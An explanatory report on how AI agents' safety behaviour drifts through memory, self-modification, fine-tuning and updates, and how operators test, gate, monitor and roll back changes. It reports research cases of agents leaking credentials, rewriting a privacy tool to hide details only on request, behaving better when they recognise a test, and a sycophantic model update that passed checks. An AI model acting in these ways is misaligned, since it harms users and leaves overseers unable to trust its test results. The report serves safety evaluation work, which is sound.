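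In all seven combinations of model and platform, credential leaks became more frequent as the routine text grew. The increase was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. With only 20 probes, those rates correspond to roughly two leaks and six. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk about configurations makes handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the added text was both long and full of such talk. Adding the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help tell them apart.

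To test whether the order of past events matters as well as their number, the experimenters shuffled the office assistants' stored interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. Violations still generally rose as memory grew, so the accumulated content appears to matter more than its order. The main exception was a design that organises memories in a tree, whose violation rate fell substantially after the individual shuffle.

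### How chance and task order shape what an agent learns

Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed a fixed stream of messages, but order can matter more when an agent's own successes and failures determine what enters its memory. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks, repeating each experiment three times and changing the order of the tasks. One method, ReasoningBank, extracts general lessons from successful and failed attempts and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

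On the WebArena benchmark, an agent without memory completed 54.8% of the tasks. Adding the ReasoningBank memory system raised this by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks were in their usual order, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the tasks were in random order, it lowered the success rate by an average of 4.5 points. The usual order begins with easier tasks, so the agent may collect sound lessons before it reaches the difficult ones, but requests in a workplace won't necessarily arrive in that order.

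Results also usually varied more between identical runs when the agent had memory. This was true in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered the two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Ye and colleagues found an example of how such differences develop. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. Travel distances are usually longer, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct. The agent then stored the method as a success and reused it on later tasks. The earlier the method happened to enter the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it.

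Giving the memory-writing model more information, including how the tasks were scored and which actions the website allowed, raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% in one random order and by 1.1 points in another. Both rates were still below the success rate without memory.

Ye and colleagues measured task success, not safety, but the refund agent's lesson could spread in the same way. Suppose a fifth of possible work histories would teach an agent to give improper refunds. A developer who tests one copy after one simulated history has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With ten independent histories, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Even if all ten copies pass, the deployed agent will form its memory from its own history, so that memory still needs testing.

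### Reusing tools in the wrong place

A stored tool can carry a mistake into later work even if the agent never reads the code again. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as writing a program to unpack an archive, and the agent could save the program as a tool. The second task involved a possible security risk, such as an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

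In another case, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify patients. This was a failure of sufficiency rather than retention, because the tool worked as before but removing those details was no longer enough to protect people's privacy.

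The 65.5% doesn't measure how much of the risk came from reuse, because an agent that wrote a new program for the second task might have made the same mistake. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related risk, in which an agent completes a task unsafely and saves the method as a skill because it worked.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares a personal-assistant agent that could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools while it worked with a control copy that couldn't. In one case, a tool had hidden sensitive details by default, and the agent rewrote it to hide them only if someone requested it.

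In the final tests, the changing agents failed 43.9% of the time and the unchanged ones never did. The experimenters had searched for tasks where only the changing agents failed, so the difference is exaggerated. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the changing agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the unchanged ones had 833, or 24%. This is better evidence that adaptation increases risk, although the search still favoured tasks likely to cause failures. In the final tests, the failure rate was highest for changes to tools, at 56%, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory procedures. Adaptation also raised task completion from 36% to 47%, so forbidding it would mean fewer completed tasks.

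Agents that import outside tools also risk importing hidden malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of them. When explicitly told to check for safety, it refused 69%.

A change to the workflow can have a similar effect without adding any dangerous code. Shao and colleagues used software to search for a better way to organise a coding agent's work. The resulting workflow generated three answers and combined them, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

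### A memory system that records risks

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, try to make memory safer without giving up its benefits. Each memory in their system includes a lesson, a score for how useful it has been and a written warning about its risks. One part of the system, the Executor, retrieves relevant lessons with high scores and uses them, along with their warnings, to solve the task. Another, the Evaluator, then judges how much each lesson contributed and updates its score:

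$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\, c\,(r - Q).$$

Here $Q$ is the old score, $c$ is the lesson's contribution, from 0 to 1, and $r$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Cheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. A new lesson starts with a score of 0.5. If its contribution is 0.8, a success raises the score to 0.58 and a failure lowers it to 0.42.

This score measures usefulness, not safety. If success meant a high customer rating, every successful refund would raise the refund lesson's score, and the agent would retrieve the lesson more often. Only the written warning would discourage the agent from following it.

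Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called Trust-Memevo to test the system. Agents collect memories while working on ordinary problems in science, mathematics, tool use and programming. The experimenters then freeze the memory and give the agents separate questions about safety, privacy, truthfulness, fairness and robustness. An agent's trust score is the percentage of these questions on which it behaves acceptably.

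The table shows results for Qwen3-32B. Each arrow goes from the trust score with an empty memory to the score after all the tasks in that subject. The prompt version adds an instruction for the model to consider safety when it writes a memory, and the guard version adds an outside safety check.

| Method | Trust: science | Trust: mathematics | Trust: tool use | Trust: programming | Tool tasks solved | Programming tasks solved |
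|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 73.0 | 58.6 | 63.8 | 46.5 | 56.8% | 84.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 80.2 → 79.9 | 55.0 → 50.7 | 77.5 → 76.2 | 46.2 → 39.5 | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| ReasoningBank with prompt | 80.2 → 80.2 | 55.0 → 51.6 | 76.5 → 75.2 | 46.2 → 39.2 | 63.0% | 83.0% |
| ReasoningBank with guard | 77.2 → 80.7 | 62.4 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 66.8 | 87.5 → 76.9 | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| TAME | 82.3 → 81.6 | 58.2 → 56.9 | 81.2 → 79.5 | 52.2 → 52.2 | 60.6% | 85.0% |

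ReasoningBank's trust score fell in every subject, most of all in programming. TAME's scores changed little, and it completed about as many tasks. The prompt hardly helped. The guard made the agent much safer in programming, but the agent's success rate on tool tasks was ten percentage points lower than with ReasoningBank alone. The guard also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 87.5% to 75.0%.

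With GPT-5.2, the guard lowered the score on the same exam by less, from 89.1% to 87.2%. Trust in tool use fell from 75.8 to 58.1 with ReasoningBank but only from 76.2 to 72.8 with TAME. With the guard, it stayed at 73.5. For this model, the guard protected tool use about as well as TAME did, and the agent solved slightly more tool tasks with the guard (45.4%) than with TAME (44.0%).

TAME's advantage doesn't come entirely from better control of its memories. With Qwen, its programming score was already 52.2 with an empty memory, compared with 46.2 for ReasoningBank. The written warnings, the only part of the system aimed directly at safety, made little difference in a test on science questions with GPT-5.2. When Cheng and colleagues removed them, the trust score fell from 80.9 to 80.2 after one set of tasks and didn't change after the next.

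### Deleting, filtering or isolating memories

Deleting old memories is the simplest defence. The recent-only design in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments did this automatically and had comparatively few violations. But an agent that remembers only recent work loses useful older lessons. On the AIME mathematics competition, Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen solved 35% of the problems without memory and 78% with ReasoningBank. In Ye and colleagues' randomly ordered web tasks, however, the agent would have done better with no memory. To judge what they would lose by deleting memories, operators need to measure how much memory helps in their own setting.

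Filtering keeps the lessons that pass a check. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, use a second model to judge whether an attempt succeeded, whether the evidence supports the lesson and whether the lesson applies more widely. Lessons that score well become active, and uncertain ones stay provisional. The system can store a failure as a warning instead of as a procedure to follow. It later uses each lesson's score to decide which lessons to retrieve, merge or archive.

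This kind of filtering raised the agent's success rate. A Qwen model on WebArena succeeded on 44.2% of tasks without memory, 50.5% with ReasoningBank, 52.0% with a single check before storage and 58.4% with MemGuard. MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It added 5 to 15 seconds per task compared with using no memory.

But MemGuard checks whether lessons are correct, and a correct lesson can still be unsafe. The refund lesson could pass because refunds did earn high ratings. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines 355 tasks that agents always solved without memory but failed with it. A language-model judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed. Only 20% of the failures came from a memory that was itself wrong. In others, the agent misused a valid memory, applied it in the wrong situation or overlooked a better one.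 Even a perfect check for false memories would therefore leave most of the failures.

Isolation prevents an agent from using memories from one setting in another. A medical assistant could have a separate store for each patient, so that one patient's records would not enter a reply to another. If a user lets a coding assistant delete old files in one project, the assistant could limit that permission to that project. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also suggest answering without memory when a monitor flags the retrieved text as risky.

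However, a useful lesson in one isolated store can't help in the others. If an assistant learns from one patient that a pharmacy has changed its opening hours, it may still give the next patient the old ones. Operators could put such general facts in a shared store, but someone would have to decide which facts are safe to share. Isolation also wouldn't have helped with the refund agent, because the agent learned the lesson and applied it in the same job.

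## Testing whether a behaviour survived

Isolated memories and gentler fine-tuning make some failures less likely, but an operator still has to check the changed system. Suppose the agent that assigns jobs to the warehouse robots has collected a month of new notes. The operator gives it 300 requests that need a person's approval, and it skips the approval on five. In March it skipped three. The agent may have become worse, or the difference may be due to chance.

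To find out, the operator needs the March version as well as its old score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a working copy of the old version, with its weights, memory, tools and settings.
2. Choose the probes and the scoring rules before running either version.
3. Put every probe to both versions several times, under the same conditions.
4. Compare the old version with itself, using two separate sets of its answers.
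5. Report the difference between the versions, its margin of error and the smallest change the test could reliably detect.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues followed the third step by testing all their memory snapshots on the same 40 probes. The fourth step is a null test, which compares a version with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The measured difference is rarely zero, because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time with no change to the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

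Test conditions also affect scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that scores for one unchanged model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. With robots, results can also vary with worn grippers, changing light and the people who reset the scene. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol that runs each policy 50 times per task on real hardware, in random order and without telling staff which version is running, so that they can't favour one.

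### How many trials a test needs

The calculation used earlier for the robot's 5,000 trips also gives the highest true failure rate $p$ that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with $n$ independent trials and no failures:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect. For 300 tests it gives 0.0099, so a system that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

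Passing 300 trials without a failure is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the new version would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time.

To detect a rise, the operator has to compare two rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general sample-size formula. For pass-or-fail trials with a separate sample for each version, it becomes

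$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039 and the denominator is 0.0004, so the test needs about 765 trials per version.

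Even with that many trials, the test would miss one such rise in five. Reducing that to one in twenty would take about 1,270 trials per version. With 300 trials per version, the failure rate would have to rise from 1% to nearly 5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference between the agent's five failures and three could easily be due to chance.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns that testers undermine their statistics if they run a few trials, look at the results and add more trials when the results are unclear. If the behaviour has not changed, and testers check at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, their false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. The paper's test for robot policies allows for repeated checks and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

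### What pairing saves, and why paraphrases count for less

Giving both versions the same probes ensures that neither fails more often only because its probes were harder. Only the probes on which the two versions' results differ then provide information about a change. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes McNemar's test, the standard method for such data.

Suppose the old version fails 1% of the probes, and the new version fails those same probes and another 2%. The operator needs about 385 probes instead of 765, and should see about eight new failures and no repairs. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of six disagreements all going the same way would be 1 in 32. Even six new failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse.

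That is the best case. Pairing saves the most probes when an update leaves most behaviour unchanged. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on almost 4% of the probes instead of 2%, and the operator would need all 765.

Repeating each probe reduces the noise in a model's answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Its example is a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing (comparing two models question by question) or repetition, another model's score must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Either technique alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

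A language model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise in test results, because that changes the behaviour being tested. An operator should test the agent at the temperature it uses in deployment.

Paraphrases are less useful than they look. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions about approvals and rewords each one six ways, for a total of 180 probes. An agent that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand most of its rewordings too. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group of six, the variance of the average is larger than for independent probes by a factor of

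$$1 + (6-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ the factor is 3, so the 180 probes carry as much information as 60 independent ones. Kaplan measured factors of up to 3 with this design. In a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that treating the questions as independent made the margin of error look a third of its true size.

According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the relevant sample size for a claim about how a robot handles unfamiliar objects is the number of different objects it has tried. A robot that lifts three kinds of box 100 times each has completed 300 trials, but its sample size for such a claim is three.

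### Measuring drift at known doses

Kaplan's October 2026 study applies these methods to disposition drift, Kaplan's term for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. It uses three batteries, or sets of probes. The self-interest battery tests whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need, and the oversight battery tests whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. Each of these two has 30 questions in six paraphrases. The third battery consists of 35 harmful requests.

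The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Because these shares are known, they can be used to check a test's accuracy, as a laboratory checks a scale with standard weights.

In the null test, which compared two samples from the same model across 40 versions and settings, the samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. In the comparisons where Kaplan separated the sources of noise, the automated scorer contributed only 2 to 16%, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better scorer.

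The smallest detectable change varied widely. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest probes, and the test could detect a drop of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable drop was about 6.5 to 11 points. The harmful-request battery could miss a change of 10 points, which is a serious weakness because most operators would want to check responses to harmful requests first.

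The result also depends on which version the adapted system is compared with. Kaplan measured most changes against a copy fine-tuned on correct advice alone, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. An operator deciding whether to install an update should compare it with the version in use, because fine-tuning on correct advice can also do damage. With reasoning off, the copy of Qwen trained only on correct advice had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 points lower than the original's, a loss that comparing the two fine-tuned copies would have missed.

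### When one score hides a change

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of probes covering seven traits. The overall score of the copy trained entirely on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score worsened by about 18 points. Averaging makes such changes harder to see, because a 14-point fall in one of seven equally weighted traits lowers the overall score by only 2 points.

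Testing each trait separately creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With seven independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes corrections that make each test stricter to allow for this. Kaplan instead wrote new questions for the two traits that had moved most. Self-interest worsened again, by 12 points, but the apparent drop in oversight was much smaller on the new questions and no longer clear. An operator who sees one alarming trait among many can also retest it with new questions.

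An overall score can improve while individual behaviours break. If the old agent fails 10 of 300 probes and the new one fails eight, including six that the old one passed, the total has improved but the agent has six regressions. One of them might be the rule about stocktaking staff in aisle 4. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) recommends no shortcut for finding such cases in advance, so the operator has to rerun the probes.

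A single new failure may be noise. *CASPER* (2026) therefore groups related test cases into "slices". Results for a slice are less noisy than those for a single case, and less likely than one overall score to hide a failure confined to one kind of case. For the warehouse agent, a slice might contain all the requests to send a robot into an occupied aisle.

### Reasoning on and off

Kaplan's most striking result came from switching off Qwen's reasoning. For each fine-tuned copy, the table shows how many percentage points its rate of desired self-interest answers fell below that of the copy trained on correct advice. It also shows how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

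| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drop: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest drop: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest drop: Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 4% | 51% |
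| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful data rose. Measurements of the model's internal state also shifted steadily, so the training had changed the model even where its answers looked normal.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, self-interest fell by 21 points when the model answered without reasoning, but by only 5 points when it reasoned first, using at most 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to hide some of the change, though less, and that result is uncertain. The experiments don't settle why reasoning has this effect. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers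 directly, or reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to take effect.

The flat results with reasoning on also depended partly on how Kaplan handled unfinished answers. In the main experiments, when the model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% copy showed a detectable drop of about 4 points.

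Turning on reasoning can make a model's answers more or less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off and found more unsafe answers with it on at every size. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in one small model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and reduced it in mid-sized ones. Since the direction varies, an operator should test every reasoning setting the agent might use. If someone shortens the reasoning to save money, earlier test results may no longer apply, even if the weights stay the same.

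It is unclear how far Kaplan's findings extend. The study covers two small models and two subjects, medical and financial advice, with one training run for most doses. Kaplan also caused the drift deliberately, using data far more harmful than most companies would knowingly use. The study shows that reasoning can hide a large change, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary updates produce one.

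### What to test besides the old cases

Probes written before an update can show whether an agent still behaves well in the situations people first thought of. The update may leave behaviour in those situations intact but cause failures elsewhere, especially in situations that resemble the new training data.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions on other subjects. When the experimenters changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code. The model looked safe on the standard questions, but when it had to format its answers to the same questions as code, 22% were harmful.

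Those datasets contained deliberately harmful examples, but acceptable data can have a similar effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned models on examples that were each appropriate in their own setting. Harmful behaviour in a related setting still increased. In privacy tests, it rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%. The updated model therefore needs to be tested even if every training example has been checked.

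The operator should therefore combine the old probes with features of the new data. If the agent has learned from staff messages, some approval requests should use the staff's shorthand. For the robot, testers might combine the yellow line with a wet floor and a new kind of box, since it could handle each alone but fail when they appear together. They should also send the robot to places that only the new policy visits, such as the loading dock.

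A test also needs to include permitted tasks, so that a system can't pass by refusing everything or standing still. The most informative tasks are close to the limit of what is allowed. For example, a robot should deliver a box along the yellow line without crossing it, and an agent should carry out a move that someone has already approved.

Latif and colleagues point out that a missing answer isn't a successful refusal, so unanswered requests need their own count, like the robots' unfinished episodes. Suppose an updated model leaves 20 of 100 harmful requests unanswered and gives eight unsafe answers to the rest. Its unsafe rate is 8% of all requests but 10% of those it answered. Kaplan found that fine-tuning on correct advice alone made Qwen run out of tokens at least once on 30% of the probes. The original model almost never did this, so counting missing answers as safe would have favoured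 the fine-tuned one.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A language model might not, because it can often tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. This measures how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising one changes how they act.

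The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so recognising a test doesn't always improve a system's results. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, in a direction that depended on whether the description was correct.

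Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these single-task results very tentative.

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same probes can mislead, because an update can change how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose both versions always behave well on probes they recognise. The old version recognises 20% of the probes and breaks a rule on 10% of the others, so its measured failure rate is 8%. The new version recognises 80% and breaks a rule on 20% of the others, so its measured rate is 4%. The measured rate has halved, but the rate in real use, where the agent doesn't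 suspect a test, has doubled from 10% to 20%.

Kaplan looked for signs of this. Two automated judges rated the probes about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. In another experiment, 100 harmful examples in the prompt led the model to mention testing on 75% of the probes, yet its self-interest answers didn't change. Kaplan therefore found no sign that recognising a test caused the measured drift. But nearly all the questions looked like tests, and the study had no real users' questions for comparison, so it can't show how the models would behave when they suspected nothing. It also didn't test a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

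Operators can make probes harder to recognise by drawing some of them from logged requests, with private details removed, and presenting them in the agent's usual environment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment, monitoring and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests. For the warehouse agent, a realistic probe might be last Tuesday's job list with one unapproved move added, sent at the usual time through the usual software to a copy of the agent that can't reach the robots.

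## Approving, monitoring and reversing updates

Tests protect people only if the results decide which version of a system runs. Suppose the developers have trained an April version of the warehouse robot's driving policy and want it to replace the March version. A reasonable process might look like this:

| Stage | What drives the robots | What the operator checks | Who may change the check |
|---|---|---|---|
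| Proposal | The March version | Both versions' results on the same probes | The safety team, before either version runs the probes |
| Limited release | The April version on two robots, the March version on the rest | Shield interventions and near misses in both groups | The safety team, before the release begins |
| Full use | The April version | The intervention rate, and any change in the floor, the loads or the site's rules | The safety team, with a written reason |
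| Reversal | The March version if it passes today's tests, otherwise nothing | The March version's results on today's tests | Nobody until the incident is over |

The last column matters because a check gives little protection if the learner can edit it, or if the April version's developers can relax it after seeing a bad result.

### Comparing the new version with the old

A promotion gate is a check that a changed version of a system must pass before it replaces the version in use. Qin and colleagues, whose shield kept their simulated robots from working, also built a gate and tested it without the shield, on a task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. After each round of training, the new version and the version in use each performed 30 fresh episodes. The new version took over only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower.

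In each of four runs, the experimenters damaged three new versions by adding random noise to their weights. The gate stopped all 12. This is weak evidence, because they chose enough noise to push the loss well past 10%, and the damaged versions earned 16 to 36% less than the versions in use. Without the gate, damaged versions went into use and reward fell by an average of 14.5%, usually for about one round of training.

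The gate also rejected 22.5% of the versions that nobody had damaged. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse, but the experiment can't distinguish correct rejections from mistaken ones. The rate was zero in two runs, and 40% and 50% in the others.

A gate like this could miss serious failures. It measures reward, so it would pass a warehouse robot that took the shortcut through the pedestrian zone. The score can also be wrong on real hardware. Luo and colleagues point out that an automatic check of whether a grasp succeeded can miss whatever its sensors don't pick up.

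The gate also compares each version only with the one before it. If five updates in a row each lost 9% of the reward, all five would pass, but the last version would earn $0.91^5$, or about 62%, of what the original earned. Operators can catch this decline by also comparing each new version with the one that engineers first approved.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

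Those checks included tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff experienced in designing the model's behaviour also talked to it. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The test scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

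The A/B test was ill-suited to catching this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had added to the training reward. If people rated flattery highly, training would make the model more flattering and the test would then record an improvement. Similarly, deliveries per hour would be a poor measure for a limited release in the warehouse, because the policy has already trained to raise them.

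Testing each part of the update separately wouldn't have been enough either. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback couldn't undo the advice people had already received, but it worked because OpenAI still had a version it trusted more.

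OpenAI then said that it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and staff judgement was the only evidence against it. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and an early trial for volunteers. Letting staff judgement block a release will probably stop some sound updates, but it lets a company act on faults that nobody has yet written a test for.

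### Monitoring a version in use

Some faults will appear only in service. Qin and colleagues tested a detector that put every new version into use and restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. The three misses all came from one run, where the losses were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, below the 15% threshold. In later tests with less damage, it missed all the mildest cases for the same reason. The detector reacts only after a robot has used the bad version, so it can supplement a gate but can't replace one.

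For the warehouse robot, the operator could monitor how often the shield overrides the policy near the yellow line. Suppose the March version's rate was 2 overrides per 1,000 approaches, and each week the operator tests whether the rate has risen, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes for 20 weeks and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

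Staff who keep checking alarms and finding nothing wrong may stop responding to them. The operator could require stronger evidence before the weekly test raises an alarm, but it would then take longer to notice a real change, and someone would have to decide in advance how many weeks to allow for.

A one-sided version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids having to fix the number of checks. The operator first picks a rate that would be worrying, say 6 overrides per 1,000 approaches, and then keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each approach, the operator multiplies the score by the probability of what happened under the worrying rate, divided by its probability under the old rate:

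- after an override, by $0.006/0.002 = 3$
- after an approach without one, by $0.994/0.998 \approx 0.996$

The alarm sounds if the score reaches 20. As long as the true rate is still 2 per 1,000, the average multiplier is $0.002 \times 3 + 0.998 \times (0.994/0.998) = 1$, so the score is like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games and can't borrow. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the operator checks the score after every approach for years.

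If the robot has six overrides in 1,000 approaches, the score rises to between 13 and 14. At that rate, the alarm would sound after an average of about 1,150 to 1,600 approaches. If overrides jumped to 60 per 1,000, it would sound after about 50 to 65 approaches.

The method is slow to raise an alarm if the robot works well for a long time and then gets worse. After 5,000 approaches at the old rate, the score would typically have shrunk to about 0.0001 and would have to climb from there to 20. Detecting a rise to 6 per 1,000 would then take about four times as long as it would from a score of 1. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. However, the permanent 5% limit no longer applies. A false alarm will eventually occur, so the operator sets the threshold based on how often false alarms are tolerable.

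The operator could instead start a new score with each update, since that is when behaviour is most likely to change. But each version would then have its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and over 20 updates the chance of at least one could climb back to 64%. To keep that overall chance below 5%, the operator would have to limit each version to 0.25%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 400 and roughly doubles the time needed to detect a change.

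These calculations assume that overrides occur independently. A dirty sensor could cause many overrides in one afternoon and trigger an alarm. The sensor would be a real problem, but not a fault in the new policy.

### Checking memories before the agent answers

Operators can run an earlier check on an agent with a memory, by inspecting what it has retrieved before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that picks out the people and details mentioned in the request and in each retrieved memory, then looks for mismatches, such as a memory about a different patient. It also uses the age of the memories and their similarity to the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect memories, answer without any memory or send the request for verification.

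The monitor's recall, the share of violations that it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the university registrar. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was much lower. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give a combined score, $F_1$, of 0.692 and 0.573. If $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}.$$

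This gives a precision of about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registrar, so nearly half the medical alarms and most of the registrar alarms were false. The figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

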